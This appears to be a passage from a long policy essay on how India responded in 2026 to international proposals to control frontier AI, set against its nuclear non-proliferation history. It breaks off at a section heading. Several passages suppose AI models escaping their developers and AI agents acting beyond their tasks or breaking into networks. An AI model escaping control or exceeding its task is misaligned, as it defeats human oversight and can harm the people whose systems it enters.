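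Together, the two columns show a problem with applying the nuclear apartheid argument to AI. Jaswant Singh could ask for equal security because nuclear deterrence, if it works, protects any country that has the weapon. It depends on a potential attacker knowing that India could identify it and retaliate. A model that has escaped its developers has no cities to threaten, and criminals who use a model may never be identified. An Indian Mythos would help India find flaws in its own software, which is a good reason to want one, but it wouldn't prevent anyone else's model from escaping and could escape itself. The demand for equality still makes sense as a response to misuse by rival states, but having the same models would not make countries equally secure against loss of control.

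### How well the comparison holds

The American defence specialists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They were responding to people such as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who had suggested modelling AI governance on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities.

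Their objection has three parts. AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, whereas the most important use of nuclear fission is in weapons. AI also has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, scarce materials that suppliers can withhold. Finally, a state gains the strategic value of nuclear weapons all at once, since even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat it, while the value of AI rises gradually as it improves.

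Indian writers describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. In AI, advanced chips come closest to meeting that condition. Nvidia dominates their design, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of the best ones, using machines it depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, to supply. But Horowitz and Kahn point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese companies to catch up in time. They also argue that better algorithms can make up for some missing hardware.

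Much of this does not apply to Kantha and Mohan, because they do not propose an atomic agency for AI. They compare the two cases only on who writes the rules and whom the rules bind. That comparison requires a few leading countries with a shared interest and a larger number of countries excluded from writing the rules, but it does not require AI to have an equivalent of uranium.

The reply has merit, but the objection weakens the fear as well as the hope. If nobody can run an effective cartel in AI, then Washington and Beijing can't run a discriminatory one, and Indians have less to worry about than their nuclear history suggests.

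Horowitz and Kahn's argument shows that a permanent division into haves and have-nots is unlikely in AI, but it does much less to show that a latecomer can ignore controls. Even imperfect controls can do harm. Nuclear controls did not stop India from testing in 1998 or from building its own reactors, but they made the work slower and more expensive. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that export controls give the controlling country a window of time before others catch up, and that delay harms a country that is already behind.

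The argument about excludability also applies unevenly across kinds of AI. As Horowitz and Kahn say, a developer can't take back a model once someone has downloaded it. Customers of a closed model such as Claude Fable 5 never receive a copy. They send requests to the company's computers, and the company can stop answering, which took an afternoon in June 2026. Indian companies that build on closed American models are therefore in a position closer to Tarapur's than to that of CIRUS. CIRUS went on making plutonium after Canada had withdrawn its help, while Tarapur needed fresh fuel from abroad every few years.

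Nuclear technology and AI are most alike in being dual-use, and the comparison reflects poorly on India. Plutonium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and a model that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. Suppliers therefore have to guess what a customer will do. India got the CIRUS reactor for peaceful research and used it to make a nuclear explosive. That diversion led suppliers to meet in London, whatever the merits of the NPT. Indian writers who mention the supplier controls but not the diversion make the controls sound like pure spite, and American officials deciding who gets access to the next model like Mythos may remember the episode differently.

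Private ownership is the difference between AI and nuclear technology with the most practical consequences. Tellis describes atomic energy in India as a state monopoly under the prime minister's personal authority, free from the usual government oversight, and the leading nuclear powers also kept the technology under government control. Companies build frontier AI and decide whom to sell it to before any government gives an order, as when Anthropic restricted Mythos on its own initiative. A country in India's position has to negotiate with firms as well as states, and firms, unlike nuclear weapons laboratories, want customers. Mohan concluded in 2023 that India would have to give its own private sector a larger role.

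AI also has no agreed threshold. The NPT's cutoff date was arbitrary and unfair to India, but nobody could dispute which side of it a country was on, because a nuclear explosion is easy to detect. Proposed limits on training AI models differ by a factor of ten thousand, and the results of capability tests depend on who runs them and how hard they try.

The lesson that India should build capability first and bargain later applies less well to frontier AI, where a country has to keep proving its capability. India could prove its nuclear capability in a single day, and it received its exemption from nuclear trade rules a little over ten years after the 1998 tests. The tests were not the only reason, since Washington also wanted a strong India next to China, but they made it clear that India would not give up the bomb. If the Indian company Sarvam trained a model equal to the best American one,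 India would have to match the best models again each year. Kantha and Mohan both conclude that India's influence will depend on what it can build at home, and both assume that this influence, once won, will last.

Horowitz and Kahn would model AI governance on organisations that set standards for technologies in general use, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They don't discuss India, but this model answers its historical complaint better than an atomic agency would, because aviation rules don't divide countries into those entitled to fly and those that must promise not to. India has also belonged to the organisation from the start. However, such rules deal mainly with products in service, and an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might escape human control during testing.

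## India's response to proposals to slow or control frontier AI

From September 2026, warnings about frontier AI turned into proposals that governments could accept or decline. By early December, there was no sign that India had joined any that aimed to slow or control the technology. Indian ministers rarely discussed these proposals directly and talked mostly about access, deepfakes and India's right to build its own models.

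### What the proposals asked for

Amodei addressed his call for a slower pace mainly to companies, and neither it nor his proposal for outside evaluators required anything of India. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, he wants the evaluators to have access like an employee's, so that they can check a company's safety practices and report misbehaviour by its models.

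The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" was for governments. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. At first 22 leaders signed, from 20 countries and the European Union. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they made three requests:

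- Companies should publish their safety protocols, accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has scientific expertise and evaluators it can trust.
- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

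The Call is not binding, and the leaders did not say where the thresholds should be. They wanted AI to stay under human control but, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes, did not plainly ask for a slowdown. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that they also did not want stronger oversight to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

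During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, traces the channel to about eight hours of talks in New York between the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Other countries have no part in the dialogue or the channel.

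China also has a multilateral project, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, when he warned that a few countries and companies might monopolise AI and offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries. WAICO is mainly a plan for cooperation and would do little to slow frontier AI development.

In November, France added another proposal, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Six governments (France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed it at the start. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

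| Proposal | What would change | India's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower pace at the laboratories | Companies improve their models more slowly and admit outside evaluators | Ministry sources see no reason to pause Indian research |
| UN Call for Control | Mandatory tests, shared incident reports, possibly a UN institution | No sign that it has joined |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments compare testing methods and warn each other of incidents | Not a party |
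| WAICO | China leads a body for AI cooperation | Has stayed out |
| Paris Call | Companies accept some outside tests and duties to warn and shut down | Not among the first six governments |

### What Indian officials said in September

The statements below run from the one that commits India most to the one that commits it least.

India's prime minister agreed to the BRICS leaders' declaration issued in mid-September at the summit India hosted in New Delhi. As MK summarises it, the leaders called for access, safety, security and international cooperation on AI, particularly for the Global South, and promised digital skills and a future-ready workforce. The declaration treated safety as one desirable goal among several. It came about a week before the UN Call but almost two months after the disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, so the leaders had the evidence that prompted the Call's signatories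 to act.

Some press accounts may confuse the BRICS declaration with the February AI summit's declaration, which has the same name. At a UN session on AI and security, the external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, said that "the New Delhi Declaration" emphasised democratic access to AI resources, secure and trustworthy systems, investment in human capabilities, and economic growth and social good. Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026), a report from the news agency IANS, presented this as a summary of the BRICS text. But his four points closely match the titles of four of the summit's seven working groups. He was probably describing the February text, or else the BRICS leaders had borrowed its headings.

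In New York, Jaishankar spoke for the whole government from prepared remarks. On 26 September he told the General Assembly that every nation has the right to shape its own AI ecosystem, with its own models and deployment strategy, according to webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026). Four days earlier he had told other countries of the Global South that AI must not create new divides. He asked them to use their existing platforms to "ensure that our concerns do not get deprioritised", Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* reports. He went somewhat further at the session on AI and security, citing the need to anticipate AI's consequences and mitigate its risks. His remarks there were mostly about the sea, and the dangers he described were human uses of AI, such as reconnaissance and searching for weak points in ports.

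Remarks by named officials on particular occasions rank below these. The most striking came from Krishnan of MeitY on 18 September at Semicon 2.0, a semiconductor event. Business Today quoted him as saying, "Existential threat that AI poses is something that people recognise." He said the frontier laboratories were working on this and that, "apart from that", many uses of AI would raise productivity.

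This is probably the plainest acknowledgement of existential risk by a serving Indian official since the laboratories' warnings, and it goes beyond anything in the declarations. Yet Krishnan said that "people" recognise the threat and left open whether his ministry does. He also treated dealing with it as the laboratories' job, a view that lets India leave the danger to others without disputing it.

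His minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had spoken a day earlier about user safety, which he called the main purpose of regulating any new technology. He thought safety was harder to achieve in AI than in nuclear power, because nuclear technology is physical and people can more easily imagine how to make it safe. Nirmala Sitharaman's remarks about AI as a double-edged sword deserve about as much weight as his. She is a senior minister, but AI is outside her department, and the harms she listed were all forms of misuse.

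The statement that became best known carried the least weight. On 21 September, the day of the UN Call, unnamed ministry sources told the Press Trust of India (PTI) that India was not at the frontier, so there was "no reason we should pause any of our research". Business Standard published the report as *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), and CNA and Kumari later centred articles on the remark.

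The sources were answering a question about whether India would slow down its own work, which hardly anybody had asked it to do. They expressed concern about safety and said the problem lay with frontier models, but took no position on whether the companies building those models should slow down, so an official who strongly supported Amodei could have given the same answer.

The sources did mention one practical step. Organisations in India must already report cyber incidents to the authorities, and the ministry was tightening the deadline for these reports and the rules on what they must contain. The sources said that an AI agent acting beyond its task counts as a cyber incident. CERT-In, the national computer emergency agency, has required reports within six hours since 2022, so the contents may matter more than the deadline. Better reports would help Delhi learn sooner that an agent has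 broken into an Indian network, but would help much less in learning that one has escaped from a laboratory in California.

### Why India stayed out of the UN call

The government does not seem to have explained why India did not sign, so its reasons have to be inferred from the text and the list of signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea did not sign either, so none of Asia's four largest economies did. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan did sign.

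The ministry's argument that India is not at the frontier explains little. Kenya, Norway and Kazakhstan don't build frontier models either, and the Call's demands fall mostly on countries and companies that do. The immediate effect for a country like India would be to receive other governments' incident reports.

A columnist in The Tribune suggests that India preferred to keep its options open. The columnist says India has consistently argued that governance must not be used to freeze the gap in capability. That is a real Indian concern, but the leaders who signed the Call had included it in the text. If India found the wording too weak, it could have asked for stronger wording, or signed and stated its objection.

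American pressure is another possible reason. President Trump opposes international controls on AI, and India depends on American models and chips. India had spent the summer negotiating for access to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme and also belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. But Australia, Singapore and the UAE belong to Pax Silica too, and they signed the Call. India's wish not to annoy Washington may have contributed without being decisive.

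Loyalty to the BRICS group explains even less. South Africa signed the Call, and so did the UAE, which joined BRICS in 2024. Both were also among the five countries Waslekar listed as possible partners for India in a core group for an AI agreement. If India takes up his idea, these two will already have committed to something similar.

The Call's content better explains why India did not sign. The declaration from India's February summit relied on voluntary measures, and the government's own Guidelines advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals unless they are necessary. The Call proposes mandatory testing and possibly a UN body to verify the results. By signing, Modi would have committed internationally to a rule that his ministry had chosen not to impose at home. That need not have stopped him, though, since Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore endorsed both the declaration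 and the Call.

In his speech to the Global South countries a day after the Call, Jaishankar also said that organisations from which India had hoped for solutions had "instead become a problem for us to solve". He was talking about multilateralism in general, but he is unlikely to be eager for a new UN body on AI, particularly one with inspection powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. India's own history with that agency may add to the reluctance.

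The Call remains open for endorsement. There is no report of India joining by early December, and nothing its ministers said in the autumn suggests they were considering it.

The Tribune column attributes India's distance from WAICO to "enduring mutual distrust" between India and China. Li's complaint that a few countries and companies might monopolise AI is close to India's own, so the disagreement is mostly about who would run the organisation. Delhi faces a similar problem with Xi's proposal at the BRICS summit that the group cooperate on open-source AI and large language models. Indian developers already build on Chinese open models, but the government does not want to depend on Beijing for them.

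### Critics who wanted India to do more

MK's Pioneer column of 14 September, published a week before the UN Call, is the most direct Indian request for a pause. He wants the pause to be temporary and verifiable. Companies would let independent evaluators see their training systems, safety practices and incident reports. Governments would agree on capability thresholds that trigger further tests or a halt, which he thinks is more useful than arguing about when artificial general intelligence has arrived.

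India's role would be to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a limited agreement with outside inspection and a fixed review date. It would also press for wider access, computing power for public purposes and systems in local languages, because a pause would otherwise keep the existing hierarchy in place. MK writes that the Modi government has not publicly argued that "some technical progress may need to slow while democratic oversight catches up".

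The thresholds and evaluators in this plan soon appeared in the UN Call, so India could have supported much of the plan by signing the Call. The pause would be much harder to achieve. MK was encouraged by support for slowing down within the American industry and by China's membership of BRICS. But Trump rejects a slowdown, and Xi talks of responsibility without offering to limit Chinese models. India has little to trade for such a concession except access to its market, which it shows no wish to use. MK's proposal for outside inspection has better prospects because two of the leading companies have already promised to admit evaluators. India could ask for their findings, or ask that some evaluators come from countries without their own laboratories.

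The Tribune's columnist argues that India should use its leverage now to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the United States and China settle the meanings and present them to everyone else. The new channel between Washington and Beijing resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, but that hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. There is no agreed definition of an AI incident, so neither side knows when to use the new channel.

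The definition of an AI incident matters a good deal to India. If an incident means an attack by one side's AI on the other side's systems, an American agent that breaks into an Indian hospital would not count. A definition based on what the agent did, wherever it did it, would cover the break-in. It would also place no burden on India, which has no frontier developer that would have to file reports.

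India would struggle to find a forum in which to make the argument. It is outside the bilateral channel and has not joined the Call, where governments would discuss shared reporting. It would also need people who can define dangerous capabilities and test for them, and the institute that should employ them did not formally exist in October.

Ayush Majumdar and Gouri Sankar Nag, two political scientists in West Bengal, made the same point more loosely in the Hindustan Times. They wrote that India should seek a seat where governments shape norms on AI incidents instead of inheriting rules from Washington and Beijing. They attribute India's passivity to its quarrel with Pakistan, which they think takes up too much of its diplomatic attention. This is at least plausible, since Jaishankar's General Assembly speech was partly a reply to Pakistan's prime minister.

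Raja Mohan and Kantha share this worry about joint American and Chinese rule-making, but some Indian scholars find it exaggerated. The international relations scholar Amitabh Mattoo argues in *The G2 illusion* (Business Standard, 2026) that the two powers have neither similar goals nor the legitimacy to run Asia together. After the September summit, they couldn't agree on whether they had discussed a memorandum on military crisis communication. Mattoo instead fears small deals that are each reasonable but gradually hurt America's partners. He is writing about diplomacy in general, but an incident channel with a private definition of "incident" would be a good example of such a deal.

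Sridhar Vembu, the founder of Zoho, draws nearly the opposite lesson from MK's. According to Kumari, he considers a worldwide pause unlikely and does not want India to wait for one. He would have India spend on basic research across many fields and stay out of the US-China rivalry. If no pause comes, shared incident reports would become more valuable to India, because the leading companies would go on releasing stronger models.

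### October and November 2026

The government acted first on domestic regulation, though slowly. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month that would focus on "safety related to AI use". Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he dwelt on deepfakes and gave industry the main responsibility for dealing with the risks.

On 25 November, Krishnan said that the papers were "in the final stages", according to Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*. Officials told NDTV, for its article *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, that the contents covered help for AI developers, fixes for gaps in existing laws, rules on who is liable for harm, and testing standards. They also described the safety institute as under consideration, nearly two years after Vaishnaw had announced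 it. The paper still had to go to other ministries and then to the public before anyone drafted a law.

Liability and testing standards could eventually help reduce extreme risk. A company that has to pay for the harm its agents cause has a reason to contain them, provided that Indian courts can hold it liable. But the officials described standards for systems that people use in India, and most of the dangerous incidents of 2026 happened before the systems involved were released.

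In mid-October Jaishankar called AI the "mother of all technologies" and asked for inclusiveness. Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026) reports that he said AI was hard to compare with other technologies, even nuclear technology, because of its many applications and the number of people it would affect. Like Vaishnaw in September, he thought AI was a larger problem than nuclear technology but did not say what governments should do about the most powerful models.

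The Paris Call followed on 9 November. France led it seven weeks after staying out of the UN Call, so a country's absence in September did not necessarily mean opposition. India was a natural candidate to sign the Paris Call because it had co-chaired the 2025 summit in Paris, but it was not among the first signatories. Those signatories declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), a statement India could probably have accepted without difficulty.

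About a week later India did sign the San Francisco Declaration, along with nine other members of Pax Silica. It calls the protection of AI supply chains a "shared endeavour". According to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, the declaration proposes working groups on "pro-innovation" policy, the adoption of AI in important sectors, and security and resilience. The security and resilience group is the closest India has to a place in the discussion that The Tribune's other columnist wants it to join. It is unclear whether the group will discuss dangerous models or only secure chip supplies. China is not in it, so any definition it produced would bind only one side of the incident channel.

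### The exchange at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent had set out the aims of the AI dialogue nine days earlier. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, in addition to the direct channel for serious incidents.

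The reported outcome mostly concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency quoted Xi only on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it rests on an interview. Kantha's request that India press every nuclear power to affirm human control therefore still has a purpose, but Indian officials don't appear to have taken it up.

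In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump also rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI. According to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a report in the Brazilian magazine Veja, the details of the incident channel were still unsettled. This was some reassurance to Indians who feared that the United States and China would quickly write rules for everyone, since the two had barely agreed on any between themselves. It also left India time to propose a definition of an incident. But Bessent said after the meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, so Washington can evidently keep technology controls without any agreement on safety.

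### Jaishankar's December speech

The fullest Indian statement after Shenzhen came on 3 December, when Jaishankar opened the Global Technology Summit in Delhi. He said India's focus was on AI diffusion. In his view, faster technological change will make the world riskier because those with new capabilities will be more willing to take risks with them. He forecast "a long period of unstable equilibrium", as the journalist Archis Mohan reports in *Rapid technological advances will make the world riskier, says Jaishankar*.

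His example of danger was the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel movement, which uses AI in its operations. He also took them as a sign that weaker powers can make up ground by being inventive. He said that capabilities produce counter-capabilities, and that India should build its own strength and find trusted partners. Leading countries might be tempted "to translate leads into outcomes", he said, but the spread of technology levels things out. The quotation is from the summary he posted, which ETV Bharat's *India Must Leverage Its Diversity, Talent And Scale In Global Tech Race* (2026) reproduces.

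The speech gives a more serious account of AI and security than India gave at its own summit in February. But the danger it describes comes from people who use AI deliberately, and stronger defence and better allies are sensible remedies for that. Press reports of the speech do not mention loss of control, the UN Call or the laboratories' appeal to slow down. An official who sees the spread of technology as a leveller will be suspicious of limits on it, and will find it hard to be enthusiastic about verification and thresholds.

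Jaishankar also recalled the strict export controls that India once had to negotiate over with the United States. According to a December 2026 report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, he said that governments used to think of technology as something to restrict, control and use to build an order, and that they now debate how to spread it. The June cut-off of Anthropic's models and the chip limits on China suggest that the older way of thinking persists, though a foreign minister seeking good relations with Washington has reason not to emphasize this.

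On the day of the speech, Jaishankar met Anthropic's head of global affairs, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and spoke of trusted partnerships. EdexLive's *Jaishankar meets Anthropic global affairs chief in Delhi* reports that the company will open a small laboratory in India in early 2027 to work with government agencies and non-profits, and that it already works with CERT-In on using AI for cybersecurity. Through this work India may learn a fair amount about what the strongest models can do, but it would learn this from the company that makes them rather than from the independent evaluators that signatories of the UN Call want.

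Krishnan said that week that India should start early on robots and other physical AI and make its own products instead of supporting inventions from elsewhere, according to IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026).

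## How far nuclear history explains India's reception of AI risk

The nuclear record that Kantha and Mohan cite as a lesson for India may also explain how the country receives warnings about AI risk. On this view, decades outside the nuclear order taught Indian officials and scholars to distrust warnings from powers that already hold a technology, and they now distrust warnings about AI for the same reason. This explanation is plausible but easy to accept too quickly, because almost any Indian objection to AI controls resembles some episode in the nuclear record.

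A fair test needs predictions that could turn out false. India never doubted that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Nehru called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, and later governments demanded disarmament for decades. They refused the NPT because it bound countries unequally, and in 1996 they refused the test ban treaty, partly because the existing powers could go on improving their weapons without explosions. But India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes every member destroy its stocks and admit inspectors, and it destroyed its own. If this experience governs how Indians react to AI, three things should follow:

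- They will accept that the danger is real.
- They will object to rules that bind some countries more than others.
- They will be open to rules that bind every country alike, even with outside inspection.

The last prediction best distinguishes this explanation from competing ones, because a government that only wanted to avoid restraints on its AI industry would refuse equal rules as readily as unequal ones.

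### Who cites the nuclear order

The table covers ten Indian opinion columns, speeches and remarks about limits on frontier AI or control over it. The third column of the table counts only references to nuclear treaties or technology export controls, because comparing AI's danger to a bomb's does not address unequal rules.

| Author and date | Background | Use of the nuclear order or technology denial | Conclusion |
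|---|---|---|---|
| Mohan, December 2023 | Foreign policy scholar | Blames India's own posturing | Drop calls for bans and build capability |
| Waslekar, 2025 | Think-tank founder and conflict mediator | Proposes an "inverse NPT" | Cap the largest training runs |
| Pankaj Saran, July 2025 | Former deputy national security adviser | Cites nuclear agreements that never took effect | Build first |
| Pant, 2026 | Think-tank scholar | Discusses Cold War rivalry but not the NPT | Offer a middle path on governance |
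| Vembu, June 2026 | Software founder | None reported | Adopt smaller open models |
| Krishnan, September 2026 | Top civil servant at MeitY | None reported | Laboratories are working on the threat |
| Mohan, September 2026 | Foreign policy scholar | One sentence, as a reason for caution | Welcome a US–China deal that reduces danger |
| Kantha, September 2026 | Retired ambassador | One sentence | Seek multilateral norms |
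| The Tribune, autumn 2026 | Newspaper columnist | Cites the 1963 hotline and the atomic agency, not the NPT | Help define incidents and thresholds |
| Jaishankar, December 2026 | Foreign minister and former diplomat | Recalls American export controls | Build strength and find trusted partners |

The six entries that cite the nuclear order or technology denial come from five people, all with backgrounds in foreign policy or security. The software founder and the electronics official cite neither. This pattern fits the nuclear explanation, but it would also appear if former diplomats used treaties to illustrate their arguments simply because they know them.

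The five accept the danger, as predicted, but so does Krishnan, and nobody reported him mentioning nuclear history. The five also reach different conclusions. Waslekar wants a binding worldwide limit, and Saran wanted India to build first. Mohan used the nuclear record in 2023 to warn against Indian posturing and in 2026 to warn against American and Chinese rule-making. People can draw different lessons from a shared history, but one that leads one writer to a treaty and another to a building programme does not predict much about which policy a writer will favour.

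The worry about rules made by two powers can also be expressed without the nuclear precedent. The Tribune's columnist does so in nearly the words Mohan had used a few days earlier, but leaves out his sentence about the nuclear order. Because the wording is so close to Mohan's, the column is poor evidence of how widespread the worry is.

### Countries with other nuclear histories

Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have different nuclear histories from India's, but as fellow BRICS members they agreed with it on a statement about AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 and on the New Delhi declaration in September 2026. Both texts emphasize the needs of the Global South. If India's nuclear past produced its emphasis on development, these countries should show less of it.

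| Country | Nuclear history | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | In the NPT since 1979, never had weapons | Joined the BRICS texts |
| Brazil | Rejected the NPT as discriminatory until 1998 | Joined the BRICS texts |
| South Africa | Built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991 | Joined the BRICS texts and signed the UN Call |
| Kenya and Singapore | In the NPT since the 1970s, never had weapons | Signed the UN Call |
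| United Arab Emirates | Gave up uranium enrichment in a 2009 agreement with Washington | Joined the BRICS texts and signed the UN Call |
| Kazakhstan | Gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil by 1995 | Signed the UN Call |
| Japan | Attacked in 1945, in the NPT since 1976 | Did not sign the UN Call |
| Britain | One of the five recognised nuclear powers | Did not sign the UN Call |

A country does not need India's nuclear record to put development first. Indonesia does so too, though it accepted the NPT early and never tested a weapon. It is a much better comparison than Brazil, which shared India's complaint about the treaty for thirty years.

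Developing countries have learned the same lesson from other disputes. Besides the climate negotiations, Abungu and colleagues cite patents, where developing countries argued that public health mattered more than protecting intellectual property. India still makes a similar complaint about farm trade. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), India voted in November for a UN text on trade but said it failed to distinguish farm support that distorts trade from public food stocks held for food security. In many fields, Indian negotiators object to rules that suit rich countries, and the nuclear order is the most dramatic example.

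The nuclear explanation only partly fits the pattern of who signed the UN Call. All the signatories in the table had accepted the nuclear rules, and Kazakhstan and the Emirates gained from doing so. But Japan and South Korea had also accepted the rules, and they stayed out along with India, as did Britain, one of the states the rules favour.

India's absence is more direct evidence against the third prediction. The Call would subject every frontier company to mandatory testing and exempt no country, which makes it closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention than to the NPT. A government that objected only to inequality should have been interested, or at least have asked for better terms. An official could reply that the signatories had in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors treat the five recognised nuclear powers differently from other states. That is a reasonable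 worry about a future UN body, but no Indian official seems to have raised it.

Two months later India did support a UN text on AI, a Russian draft that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved in late November by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing the UN, reported 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets reported 42. The draft opposes a monopoly of AI by a few companies and states, asks for wider access for developing countries and does not cover military uses. Russia's deputy UN envoy said it was meant for states that want a digital future "without the diktat" of certain countries and corporations, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The Russian news site Nakanune lists India among the supporters, along with Brazil, China, Egypt, Iran and Qatar.

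This is the best evidence for the second prediction in India's record on AI at the UN. India stayed out of a text about controlling the most dangerous models and then voted for one about who owns them. However, the vote does not separate the effect of nuclear history from other causes, because Egypt and Qatar are NPT members and voted the same way. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural, and the European Union said that the draft pre-empted a separate UN process, so the opponents were not defending monopoly.

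### India's votes on military AI

The nuclear explanation should fit military AI at least as well as it fits the AI summits, because the foreign ministry conducts India's arms control diplomacy, the work closest to the old nuclear disputes, while MeitY has led on the summits. On 1 November 2023, the day of the Bletchley Declaration, a UN committee voted on the first resolution about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the resolution, proposed by Austria, expressed concern about an arms race and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and write a report. The committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with India, Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia voting against.

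On a single day, India accepted a warning of catastrophic harm from civilian AI and opposed a resolution requesting a report on AI weapons. Neither text was binding, and the resolution created no privileged group of states, so resentment of unequal rules cannot explain the vote. Pakistan is even stronger evidence against this explanation. It never signed the NPT, tested weapons in 1998, and did not get the exemption that India received, yet it was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

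A more convincing reason is that India wants autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists it among the countries that have been investing heavily in military AI to develop such weapons for land, sea and air. At the same UN meeting, India explained its abstentions on two other subjects. It said it shared the goal of a world without landmines but preferred an agreement that allowed for the defence needs of states with long borders. It also said it supported the aim of the Arms Trade Treaty but was still reviewing the treaty in light of its security interests. In both cases India gave defence reasons and did not complain of discrimination.

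India's preference for certain forums may owe more to the nuclear past. Indian diplomats have generally wanted to keep autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty body in Geneva, and one of them chaired its expert group in 2017 and 2018. The body works by consensus, so any member can block a text. In 1996 India blocked the test ban treaty in another consensus body in Geneva, but other governments took the text to the General Assembly and adopted it there. An official who remembers this has good reason to want new weapons rules negotiated where India can block them. However, the United States also defended the Convention as the forum in 2023, and it still voted for that year's General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

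India has seemed less isolated since then. Only three countries opposed a second resolution in December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and India seems to have abstained. On 21 November 2026, the Geneva body's 128 members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left its legal status open. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) identifies the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". India could have blocked the plan but did not, which fits a preference for a forum where it keeps a veto.

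India has also stayed out of the voluntary declarations on responsible military use of AI, including the American-led declaration of 2023 and the texts from the summits in The Hague and Seoul. These apply principles such as human responsibility for the use of force equally to all signatories. India likewise stayed out of the UN Call, and the nuclear explanation does not predict either decision.

Nuclear history is a somewhat better explanation of India's position on AI in nuclear weapons themselves. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". That phrase would have fit an Indian speech of the 1980s. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First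 Committee*. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against. India, China and Pakistan did not, although India may have abstained. The vote shows how hard it would be to carry out Kantha's proposal that India press every nuclear power to affirm human control.

Indian diplomats seem willing to vote almost alone when they think a text affects the country's defence. In November 2026 only India and Israel voted against a resolution, backed by Pakistan, on regional control of conventional arms, while 180 countries supported it. Mint's *Why did India and Israel oppose Pakistan-backed arms control resolution at UN?* quotes the Indian delegate's argument that a balance within one region is unrealistic because security concerns extend beyond it, presumably a reference to China. The resolution gave a "special responsibility" to states with larger military capabilities, which in South Asia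 means India, so a smaller neighbour was asking India to accept an unequal obligation.

### The timing of India's change of tone

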